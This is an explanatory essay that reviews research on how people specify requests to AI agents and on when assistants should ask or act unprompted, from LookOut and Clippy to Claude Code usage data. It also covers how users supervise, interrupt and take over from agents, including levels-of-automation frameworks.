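Other people could write the request well if they knew what to ask for. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the "gulf of envisioning", the distance between what a person first has in mind and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it.

Their example is a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor". The occasion is a retirement party, Taylor is a close friend who plays golf, and the toast should be funny and last about five minutes, but the prompt mentions none of this. Subramonyam and colleagues describe three gaps that the user faces:

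- **Capability:** The user has to work out what the task involves and which parts of it the model can handle. People who write a toast themselves discover this as they go, but people who delegate it have to plan without that help.
- **Instruction:** The user has to find words that produce the intended effect. "Funny" and "heartfelt" lead to different speeches, and even small changes of wording can matter.
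- **Intentionality:** The user has to judge the draft. Someone who never thought about what a good toast for Taylor would contain has little to compare it with.

The instruction gap is close to Nielsen's articulation barrier. The other two gaps can affect even excellent writers, who may type a fluent request and still not know whether the answer could have been better.

According to Subramonyam and colleagues, starting with a rough request and improving it often works, but people tend to become attached to the first solution they see. If the agent's first Chicago itinerary has Ana flying in on Monday night, she may look for a better Monday flight and never consider an early one on Tuesday.

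Their paper presents a theory, supported by earlier research on thinking and a review of existing tools, but it doesn't test users. Later studies show that people do have such difficulties. In a survey reported in *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025), 68% of participants found it hard to choose the right level of detail for software tasks, and 47% had trouble making sure the model understood the context. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the right level of detail is hard to judge because vague prompts produce generic code, while very specific ones can restrict the model too much. The review also describes users who get stuck when faced with an empty text box.

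Students report similar trouble. *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026) invited comments on prompting, and 40% of those who responded said their prompts did not match what they meant. One had explained everything in great detail and found that "it still does not understand what I mean". Only 12.8% of the students commented, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

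Surveys like these record what people find difficult, but they can't distinguish a user who doesn't know what to ask from a model that handles a good request badly. The questions Wen and colleagues collected are more direct evidence. The researchers who asked them eventually added the missing details, but only after an answer had shown them what was missing or given them the right terms.

Designers have tried several ways to help people say what they want. Suggested requests show people what a system can do, but Subramonyam and colleagues found the examples on ChatGPT's start page too general to help anyone plan a particular task. Clarifying questions can draw out missing details, and a system can offer several drafts for the user to compare.

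Another approach puts controls beside the text box. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) aims to let people directly adjust subjective qualities of a text, such as its tone, and see the effect. A user who can't say how formal the toast should be could move a slider until it sounds right. This brings back part of direct manipulation, as Nielsen expected.

The tests so far are modest. After trying the *OOPrompt* prototype, 14 participants felt strongly that the idea was worth pursuing, while five were unsure, partly because the prototype was slow and limited. Several asked for a way to exclude things, because they were surer of what they didn't want than of what they wanted. Separate controls also made it easy to ask for things that clash, such as a horror story for children, which made the model's answers worse.

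*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) compared a chatbot with a conventional dashboard. People often felt that the chatbot took less effort, but it was clearly faster in only two of the four tasks. The paper suggests that people using a chatbot have less need to read charts but need to ask clear questions. If so, the better interface depends partly on which of these skills a person has.

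### Repeated and remembered preferences

Even a well-written request may not last beyond one conversation. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) lists as a common complaint that every prompt feels like starting from scratch. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* notes that within a conversation, preferences get scattered across many messages, which makes it hard to tell which instruction produced which part of a draft.

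ChatGPT's custom instructions let people write down standing preferences once. Subramonyam and colleagues note that this requires users to foresee what they will want in later tasks. An agent can avoid that problem by learning from what its owner does, as OpenAI's dots learn from feedback.

Learned preferences save users from repeating themselves, but they can also make it harder to see why an agent made a decision. Suppose Ana's agent has learned that she always books cheap hotels. It books another one in Chicago, although her employer is paying this time and she would rather stay near her meetings. She can't tell from the booking whether the agent was following her request, an old habit or a default setting.

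Nielsen's remedy is a memory that people can see and edit. They could correct what the system has stored about them, override it for one task or delete it. Ana could then keep "prefers cheap hotels" for holidays and switch it off for work trips. The proposal is sensible, but Nielsen bases it on general usability principles and reports no test. It would also help only people who look at what is stored, and a long list of remembered habits may get as little attention as any other settings page.

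There is less evidence about this problem than about the other two. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, removing stated preferences usually hurt answers less than removing the scope or technical terms, and often made no significant difference. But those answers were scored with a fixed marking scheme, and a user who had asked for a comparison and received an essay might have given a lower score.

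### Does prompting skill still matter?

Many of these difficulties may fade as models improve. Nielsen warned in 2023 that prompt engineering, the job of writing effective prompts, would not be a lasting career. He compared prompt engineers to the specialists who searched medical and legal databases for other people until Google let anyone search. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) notes that stronger models may gain less from complex prompts. The one-point gap that Jin and colleagues found also suggests that special techniques now add little.

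Models can also work out some of what people leave unsaid. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed. Stating every requirement did not reliably help, because requirements can conflict and the models could follow only a limited number of instructions.

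Better models should reduce the need for clever wording more than the need to supply information. However capable Ana's agent becomes, it can't deduce her budget if she has never mentioned it and no document or past purchase reveals it, though it could at least detect that this information is missing.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that what the user knows still matters. Claude read each session's transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. In sessions involving similar kinds of work, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, and users at the intermediate level or above did so 28% to 33% of the time. Success counted as verified if there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing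 any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Most of the benefit of expertise appeared between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes.

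These figures can't show whether the experts succeeded because they knew more or because they wrote better prompts. Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions, so the rating partly measures prompting. Knowledge and prompting skill are also hard to separate in practice, since the accountant can write a precise request only because she knows the rules.

Expertise might also help people use the answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) suggests that people who understood AI better were better at deciding what to do with the model's information, though not at getting it. But only one of 20 measures differed significantly, which is about what chance would produce.

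In Anthropic's data, a typical expert prompt also led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice prompt. So experts, who least needed the agent to guess what they wanted, had it do the most between messages.

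## Who acts first: questions, suggestions and unprompted action

When a request leaves something out, an assistant can guess, ask, or wait for the person to say more. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly guessed. Assistants that look for work before anyone makes a request, as OpenAI's dots do, face a similar choice. Mixed initiative means that either the person or the system may take the next step.

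The standard account, Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), cites the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. Horvitz thought the advocates of automated help and direct manipulation had drifted apart, and he wanted software that combined the two approaches. Many of his twelve principles deal with the frequent uncertainty about what a user wants.

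### LookOut, an assistant for email

Horvitz's example was LookOut, an experimental add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to check their calendar or schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to correct and save.

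The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort messages. The developers trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut then continued to learn from its user, storing a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

Horvitz expected wrong guesses and tried to limit the trouble they caused users. When LookOut could not work out a day and time from a message, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. If LookOut asked a question and got no answer, it showed a brief apology and disappeared.

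LookOut also avoided offering help too soon. Horvitz recorded how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted the delay before its offers to match.

### When to wait, ask or act

LookOut chooses among its three options using a rule from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Suppose Ana opens an email in which a colleague suggests meeting next week, and let p be the probability that she wants to schedule the meeting now. Each option has one value, or utility, if she does and another if she doesn't. The utilities in this table are invented for illustration.

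| Option | Utility if Ana wants to schedule | Utility if she doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5p |

Acting without asking is ideal if Ana wants the appointment, but if she doesn't, a calendar pops up over the message she is reading. Asking first takes a little of her time either way. Doing nothing still has some value if she wants the appointment, because she can open the calendar herself.

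The expected utility of an option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how likely each case is. For asking, that is 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.7 + 0.1p. The assistant should choose whichever option has the highest expected utility, so two thresholds matter:

- **From waiting to asking:** The two options are equally good when 0.9 − 0.5p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.33.
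- **From asking to acting:** The two options are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 0.78.

The assistant should therefore wait below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. If it cannot ask, it should switch from waiting to acting at 0.6.

Now suppose acting means sending invitations to Ana's colleagues, which she can't take back. If a wrong action is worth −2 instead of 0, the expected utility of acting becomes p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2. Acting is then better than asking only when p reaches 0.93. (Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from zero to one, but rescaling these numbers to fit would not change the thresholds.) An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore fill in a draft appointment without asking, but ask before sending the invitations.

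The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the assistant should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the assistant should act even when it is less sure.

### Where the rule breaks down

How well the rule works depends on its utilities, which someone has to guess. If an unwanted question is worth 0.5 to Ana instead of 0.7, the range in which the assistant should ask shrinks to 0.5–0.71. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. In a product without such settings, the company decides how readily the assistant interrupts people.

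The assistant's probabilities can also be wrong, and overconfidence does the most damage when a mistake is permanent. A well-calibrated assistant is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose instead that it reports 95% and is right only 80% of the time. If Ana can undo the action, the error hardly matters, because acting has a true expected utility of 0.80 and asking has 0.78. If she can't undo it, the assistant will still act, because 95% is above the threshold of 0.93, but the true expected utility of acting is then only 0.4, about half that of asking.

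The rule also treats each decision separately, so it doesn't account for how interruptions add up. Ana may not mind one question about her calendar, but a tenth in the same afternoon is likely to irritate her. If the utility of asking were 0.17 lower, asking would never be the best option, however uncertain the assistant was. A designer can lower that utility each time the assistant interrupts, but has to guess by how much.

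Researchers have recently adapted this reasoning to language models. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask a question only if the likely improvement in the result outweighs the user's effort in answering. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant that also considers whether the user could correct a mistake afterwards. The assistant completed tasks more successfully than the alternatives tested and asked fewer questions. This is good evidence that asking selectively can work, though the method still needs a numerical estimate of the user's effort.

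In long tasks, the assistant must also decide when to ask questions. Theories about when to ask predict that a question's value depends on its timing, but *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that earlier work had not measured this effect.

### How Clippy failed

The best-known failure of unprompted help is the Office Assistant, which Microsoft included in Office 97. Its most famous character, an animated paperclip called Clippy, popped up, displayed the message "It looks like you're writing a letter" and offered help.

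*Lumiere Project* describes prototypes that Horvitz's group built from 1993 to estimate what help a user needed and whether they would mind an interruption. Suggestions appeared in a small window that closed by itself if the user ignored it. A slider, which the group called a "volume control", let users choose how much the system interrupted them.

Microsoft used probabilistic methods from Horvitz's group to interpret questions that users typed, but the Office team used a simpler set of fixed rules for unprompted tips. Horvitz writes that the researchers were concerned these rules would distract people. His account is plausible, but he is describing a decision that went against his own group. Office shipped without the group's design for unprompted help, so Clippy's failure is not evidence of how well that design would have worked.

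*A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, from SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, gives two reasons for the hostility. Experienced users found Clippy condescending, and new users tired of seeing the same suggestion repeatedly. It cites the Microsoft engineer Chris Pratley, who said the assistant was "optimized for first-time use". By Horvitz's rule, repeated refusals should have made Clippy interrupt less often, because each one is further evidence that the user doesn't want the offer.

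Some people also disliked being watched. The online magazine Salon (1997) called the assistant a step in an "Orwellian direction" because it monitored users so that it could offer help before they asked. This objection applies even to a well-timed assistant, which has to observe people to judge when to interrupt them.

Microsoft stopped turning Clippy on by default in April 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026). The company had spent more than 25,000 hours on usability studies for Office 97. Those studies may have missed the problem with Clippy because a short test shows how people react to a tip the first time they see it, but not the twentieth.

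Even clever advice can be unwelcome when it interrupts people. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes PEARL, an AI assistant that gave players of a computer game feedback after each change they made. Four of the ten players complained about the interruptions, although several of them liked its explanations when they asked for them.

### Why Claude Code stops to ask

Current agents do ask questions, and the best figures on when they do so come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. These were the most common reasons it stopped itself:

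| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was to clarify an unclear request. Claude stopped most often to let the user choose between approaches. When Claude offers such a choice, the user makes the final decision, but Claude decides whether to raise it and which options to present. Ana had similar control when she picked between two hotels her agent had selected.

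Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic suggests that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. Asking more on harder tasks fits Horvitz's rule, since they usually leave more room for doubt about what the user wants.

Asking more often doesn't mean that Claude asks at the right time. To judge the timing, researchers would need to know what would have happened if Claude had carried on. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before making changes, could affect the figures. Claude also classified the reasons itself, and the data cover a single product used mostly for programming.

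*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) gives more direct evidence of bad timing. It had models choose when to contribute to group conversations and found that they tended to speak too early.

### Does unprompted help make people faster?

Some of the most useful experiments involve programming, because researchers can measure both the work and people's reactions to the assistant. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked 65 students to program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unprompted. Students' code passed 12% to 18% more of the tests with the second chatbot, depending on which of its three versions they used.

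How much students liked the help depended heavily on how the assistant offered it. Two versions waited 20 seconds between suggestions and showed three at a time, and between 80% and 90% of the students who used them preferred them to the ordinary chatbot. The third version waited five seconds and showed five suggestions at a time. Only 47% of its users preferred it, and some called it "annoying" or "distracting", even though their code also passed about 12% more tests. A company that measured only output might conclude that the third version was nearly as good as the other two.

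Some of the performance gain probably came from the unprompted assistant's access to the students' code rather than from its initiative. The ordinary chatbot couldn't see the code, so students had to describe their problem or paste it in. Chen and colleagues also removed some guidance from the prompts behind the version that made suggestions more often, so the frequency of suggestions may not be the only reason people disliked it.

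Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found less benefit. Eighteen programmers each did three tasks, one with an assistant that mostly waited for requests and two with versions that stepped in unprompted. They rated the waiting assistant's disruption at 1.56 on a seven-point scale. The version that sent messages and edited code without showing where it was working scored 4.61, and the one with a visible cursor scored 3.78, though the difference between these two could easily be due to chance.

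Unprompted help did not significantly change how long the tasks took, but it reduced the time people spent making sense of each response from 34.5 seconds to about 19. Pu and colleagues suggest this was because the help arrived when it was relevant. Another possibility is that people save their harder questions for when they ask for help themselves, and those answers take longer to understand.

### Finding a good moment

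Developers are more receptive to an AI assistant's suggestions when they have just finished something. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professionals for five days as they used an assistant that offered to improve their code. They opened 52% of the offers that came after a commit, which saves a finished change to the project's history. They opened 31% of the offers that came just after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

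Opening an offer is a weak measure of success. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, though 66% said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster. Engagement rates stayed steady over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the appeal was more than novelty. But the number of computers with active users fell from 18 to eight, so the rates may have held steady because developers who disliked the assistant stopped using it.

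Pu and colleagues also found that breaks between tasks were usually good times for the assistant to offer help. People responded to about two-thirds of the offers it made after they ran their program. Signs of what a person intended were less reliable. The assistant treated code comments as requests for help, but one programmer used them as notes to himself.

Pauses are especially hard to interpret. Pu and colleagues' assistant treated inactivity as a sign that a programmer had attention to spare, but many inactive programmers were thinking hard. Chen and colleagues' assistant also made suggestions during pauses, yet most students liked its calmer versions. One likely reason is that it showed one-line summaries that students could ignore, while Pu and colleagues' assistant could change the programmer's code. By Horvitz's reasoning, Chen and colleagues' assistant could make more wrong guesses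 because each one did less harm.

Asking first isn't always more considerate, because people are expected to answer a question but can easily ignore information on a screen. *ProAgent* (2025) tested assistants that offer help in daily life. Participants found some of them less useful because they often asked whether the person needed help instead of simply giving the information.

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, recommends that agents respond to requests by default and keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum. This is a sensible starting point, since people tolerate them poorly. But an assistant that only responded to requests would also withhold the suggestions that most students in Chen and colleagues' study welcomed.

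### Letting people set the timing

One compromise is for users to decide in advance when the system should step in. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 people solving Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars out of the way to free a red one. A third of them could press a button for help. Another third set a timer before each puzzle, for example to get five moves of help after ten seconds of inactivity. The rest had no help.

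Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the AI made. They received their average remaining balance as a bonus, so both hesitating and getting help cost them real money. The AI was a search program that always found the shortest solution, so the two groups with help got moves of the same quality.

All three groups made similar progress. Help reduced wasted moves, but the timer group ended up with less money than the group without help. The timer group still rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the button group, and rated the quality and amount of help at 4.8, compared with 3.8.

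These differences are suggestive but weak. Neither was statistically significant until Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got in the puzzles. The timer could have affected both, which makes the adjusted results hard to interpret. With 22 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

Each person chose how long the timer should wait, so the result also gives little evidence about whether an AI can judge the right moment for itself. It fits better with the idea behind LookOut's adjustable thresholds, that people can let a system act first and still control when it does.

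Users may differ in when they want an AI to help. Luo and colleagues asked people who had solved puzzles alone what kind of help they would have liked. Ten of the 12 who planned their moves systematically wanted help only on request. Five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted the AI to step in after failed attempts.

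## How much to hand over, and how people take control back

In the puzzle experiment, people could decide when the AI stepped in. With an agent that may work for an hour, they also have to choose how much it can decide on its own, and they need a way to stop it or take over. Engineers have been drawing up scales for dividing such work between people and machines since the 1970s, using different definitions of control.

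### Ten levels, four stages and five roles

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation for remotely operated underwater robots. Suppose a customer emails Ana asking for a refund because a parcel came late. This table applies the scale to that request, using the condensed version that later papers usually print.

| Level | What happens to the customer's email |
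|---|---|
| 1 | Ana decides and replies without help |
| 2 | The program lists all her options |
| 3 | The program narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The program suggests one reply |
| 5 | The program sends that reply if Ana approves |
| 6 | The program sends it unless Ana objects within a set time |
| 7 | The program sends it, then tells Ana |
| 8 | The program sends it and tells Ana only if she asks |
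| 9 | The program sends it and tells Ana only if it decides to |
| 10 | The program handles everything and ignores Ana |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If Ana is at lunch, the assistant holds the reply for her approval at level 5, but at level 6 it sends the reply because she isn't there to stop it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards, so the scale covers information as well as decisions.

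It says little about how the program found out that the parcel was late. At level 4, Ana seems to be making the decision herself, but if the program looked up the wrong order, she is building on its mistake. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation:

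- **Gathering information:** finding the order and the delivery record.
- **Analysing it:** working out that the parcel was nine days late and that the shop's policy allows a refund.
- **Deciding:** choosing a full refund, a partial one or none.
- **Acting:** paying the money and sending the reply.

Ana could automate the first two stages completely, choose between two refunds herself, and let the program pay once she approves. The level of automation then differs between stages, so a single number can't describe it. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing the levels mainly by their effects on the person, such as mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Even when Ana makes the decision, the program influences it by gathering the facts. If it misses two earlier complaints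 from the same customer, she will choose a refund without knowing about them.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* starts from the user instead, and names each level after the role that person has left.

| User's role | Who does what with the refund | How Ana can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Ana plans and writes the reply, and asks the agent to look things up | She is in charge throughout |
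| 2. Collaborator | Ana and the agent divide the work and share a draft | She can edit anything or take over the agent's part |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks Ana how generous she wants to be | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent chooses a refund and asks Ana to confirm it | She can approve or reject it, and help if the agent gets stuck |
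| 5. Observer | The agent refunds the customer, and Ana can read the log | She can only switch it off |

Agents at levels 3 and 4 ask the user different kinds of questions. In the essay's example, an agent is writing a report on the economics of AI. At level 3 it asks what the user wants the report to be like, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

The essay mainly argues that a system's independence is a design choice, separate from its ability. A very capable agent can check with its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. To measure independence, the essay proposes letting an agent try a set of tasks alone, then adding help one role at a time until it succeeds. This would partly measure how much help the agent needs, which depends on its ability as well as its design.

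*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to classify the agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter governance at higher levels. But when Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) put the roles in a draft survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the developers who tested it found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

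The same names can also mean different things in other scales. In the table above, the user is the consultant, at level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which collects several scales, includes one in which the AI is the consultant, at level 2.

### Shneiderman's second dimension

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that more automation need not mean less human control. All these scales make that trade-off easy to assume, and he admitted having repeated the assumption in his own textbook. He replaced the single line from manual to automatic with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design can be high on both.

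His everyday example is a phone camera. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, but the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to focus somewhere else, which might have prevented the blurred photographs from the 1997 debate.

Shneiderman also compares four ways of giving pain relief after surgery:

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
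| **Low automation** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock prevents doses too close together |
| **High automation** | A machine chooses doses from sensor readings | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine works out a safe dose |

The machine that works from sensors alone can't measure how much pain the patient feels. Adding the trigger gives it that information and keeps the safety calculations.

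He doesn't recommend high control for everything. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, while people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against excessive automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers were so confident in an automatic system that it wasn't in the manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it.

These examples are convincing about control over results, but less so about control over method. People using a phone camera don't usually choose the aperture, and are happy not to. The camera also does one well-understood job and shows its result at once, whereas an agent told to "sort out the refunds" is much less predictable. Shneiderman placed complex, poorly understood tasks at the frontier of research. He also called for objective measures of control and automation, without which it is hard to say how much of either a design provides.

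So the single line accurately shows how control over the steps is divided, since any step the agent chooses is one the user doesn't. But it can give a false picture of whether people get the result they want and can change it if they don't. The five roles have the same weakness because they tie greater independence to weaker controls. But Ana's agent could work for an hour without asking her anything and still let her take over at any moment.

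### What people hand over to Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code is the largest record of how people divide work with an agent when they can choose for themselves. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew much longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes.

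The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, as well as better models. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Claude Code normally asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

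Anthropic attributes this to experienced users moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The reasons for interrupting fit that explanation fairly well. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which usually takes some understanding of what Claude is doing. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

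Experienced users may instead interrupt more because they check less beforehand. Someone who approves each action can stop a mistake before it happens. With approval turned off, they have to interrupt to correct it, perhaps after several more steps have built on it. More interruptions could therefore mean that more mistakes get through, rather than that people have become better at spotting them.

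The interruption rate could also rise even if people watch no more closely. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and if their turns are longer, they have more time to interrupt each one. In Anthropic's later study, each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A user who interrupts once in a turn of 100 actions is not supervising more closely than one who interrupts once in a turn of five.

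The two explanations probably describe different people, or the same person at different times. We can't decide between them without knowing how many errors each group missed, which the figures don't include. Results inside Anthropic are mildly encouraging. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that people can step in less and get better results, though the models also improved during that time and the users worked for the company that made them.

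### Evidence from other developers

Interviews and surveys reveal supervision that Claude Code's logs can miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the task. Someone who limits what an agent can access before turning off approvals may be more careful than the approval figures suggest.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agents. Sheridan's older account of supervision has five stages: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The researchers used the developers' diagrams to revise this into seven stages, including waiting, reviewing the result and fixing things by hand.

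Park and colleagues applied this scheme to discussions on Reddit and found that some developers put more effort into the plan so that less would go wrong later. Others gave some of the supervision to a second agent. This saves effort, but the developer then has to decide how closely to supervise the second agent.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruiting them mainly through social media and a paid research platform. How much independence developers gave their agents depended much more on the person than on the kind of work. Developers intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. These problems are mostly about what the developer wanted, so people who hand over the coding still seem to keep control of the goal.

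Most of the developers surveyed said agents had lightened their workload, but many still found supervision mentally demanding. The survey also partly supports the less flattering explanation of Anthropic's figures, since developers who granted agents more independence more often approved actions without looking closely. But people chose whether to take part, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 responses because of problems such as suspiciously fast answers. The results are therefore better evidence that some developers work this way than of how many do.

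All of this concerns programming, where developers can run tests on an agent's work, compare it with the previous version and review it before release. A lawyer checking a contract may need almost as much expertise to verify it as to write it, so letting the agent carry on and correcting it later could be riskier. Software made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample, which covers other companies' products built on its models. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.

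Anthropic's data can show what a very large number of programmers did with one product up to early 2026, before always-on agents such as OpenAI's dots reached consumers. They can't show whether people in other jobs, such as accountants, would or should supervise agents in the same way. Anthropic uses the data to argue that regulators should not require human approval of every action. The company sells the agents such a rule would slow down, but it reasonably proposes asking instead whether people can monitor the work and intervene effectively.

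### Stopping, taking over and handing back

To intervene effectively, users need more than a way to stop an agent. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems and identified six recurring designs. One of these lets users interrupt the agent by pausing or stopping it, or take over and do the work themselves. In OpenAI's Operator, for example, users could take control of the browser the agent was using. In a research system called Cocoa, they could take over individual steps of a plan.

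Suppose Ana's agent is working through 40 refund requests. During the thirteenth, she notices that it has been refunding postage, which the shop doesn't do, and she presses stop.

If the agent stops immediately, it may have paid the customer without sending the message that explains the payment. If it finishes the request first, another wrong refund goes out. Feng and colleagues point out that designers must choose between these behaviours and decide how to reverse recent actions. Ana will probably not know which behaviour her agent's designers chose until she presses the button.

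She then takes over and handles the fourteenth request. When she hands the work back, the agent has to register what she did, or it may refund that customer again. It also has to learn why she stepped in, or it could go back to refunding postage on the fifteenth request.

In the late 1970s, the operator of an experimental robot arm at MIT could press a button to freeze the arm, or pull the control stick to take over from the computer. When the operator took over, the stick and the arm were often in different positions, and the operator could not carry on until they matched. With a software agent, the mismatch is between what the user believes has happened and what the agent has done.

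Feng and colleagues describe several other designs that could make a sudden takeover less necessary. An agent can display its plan and actions as it works. Users can set rules, such as requiring the agent to ask before any payment over $50. In "watch mode", the user must directly supervise the agent while it works with sensitive material such as email or bank accounts. Feng and colleagues doubt that this guarantees attention. They compare it to Tesla's rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel, which drivers can follow without watching the road.

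They want regulators to consider requiring such designs, partly so that companies can't remove them for convenience. Their survey shows that the controls exist, but it didn't test how well people use them. Zhu and colleagues also recommend that users be able to override an agent at any point, and that the user and the agent share the work of recovering from a mistake. In Ana's case, the agent could list the 13 refunds and calculate the overpayments, leaving her to decide whether to ask for the money back.

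### What can't be undone, and why it is hard to come back

Undo works best for changes inside a system that keeps earlier versions, such as edits to a document or code. It works badly once something has left that system. Ana can send a second email correcting the first, but she can't make the customers forget the first. She may recover the overpaid postage, but only if the customers or the bank cooperate. Deleting a file is permanent if nobody kept a copy.

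An agent can also cause permanent effects just by reading a file. Wu and colleagues note that opening a file can expose a password or other secret, and that this may leave no trace in the code the agent produces. Restoring the previous version of the code doesn't undo the exposure.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and judged about 8,000 of them, or 0.8%, irreversible. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action is probably higher, because one job can involve hundreds of harmless file edits and a single email at the end.

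People also have trouble returning to work they haven't been following. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns in a design standard that people cannot stay aware of a system passively. If they have little to do, they may understand less of what is happening and respond more slowly in an emergency. This is one reason to use intermediate levels of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that researchers had proposed these levels to keep operators involved.

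The warning comes from aviation, where seconds can matter. Someone returning to a coding agent usually has more time, but may have a lot to read. After a 45-minute turn, they need to know what the agent did, what it assumed and what it left half finished. In the study by Sabouri and colleagues, spreadsheet users could explain an agent's work better when they had followed it step by step, even on a single short task.

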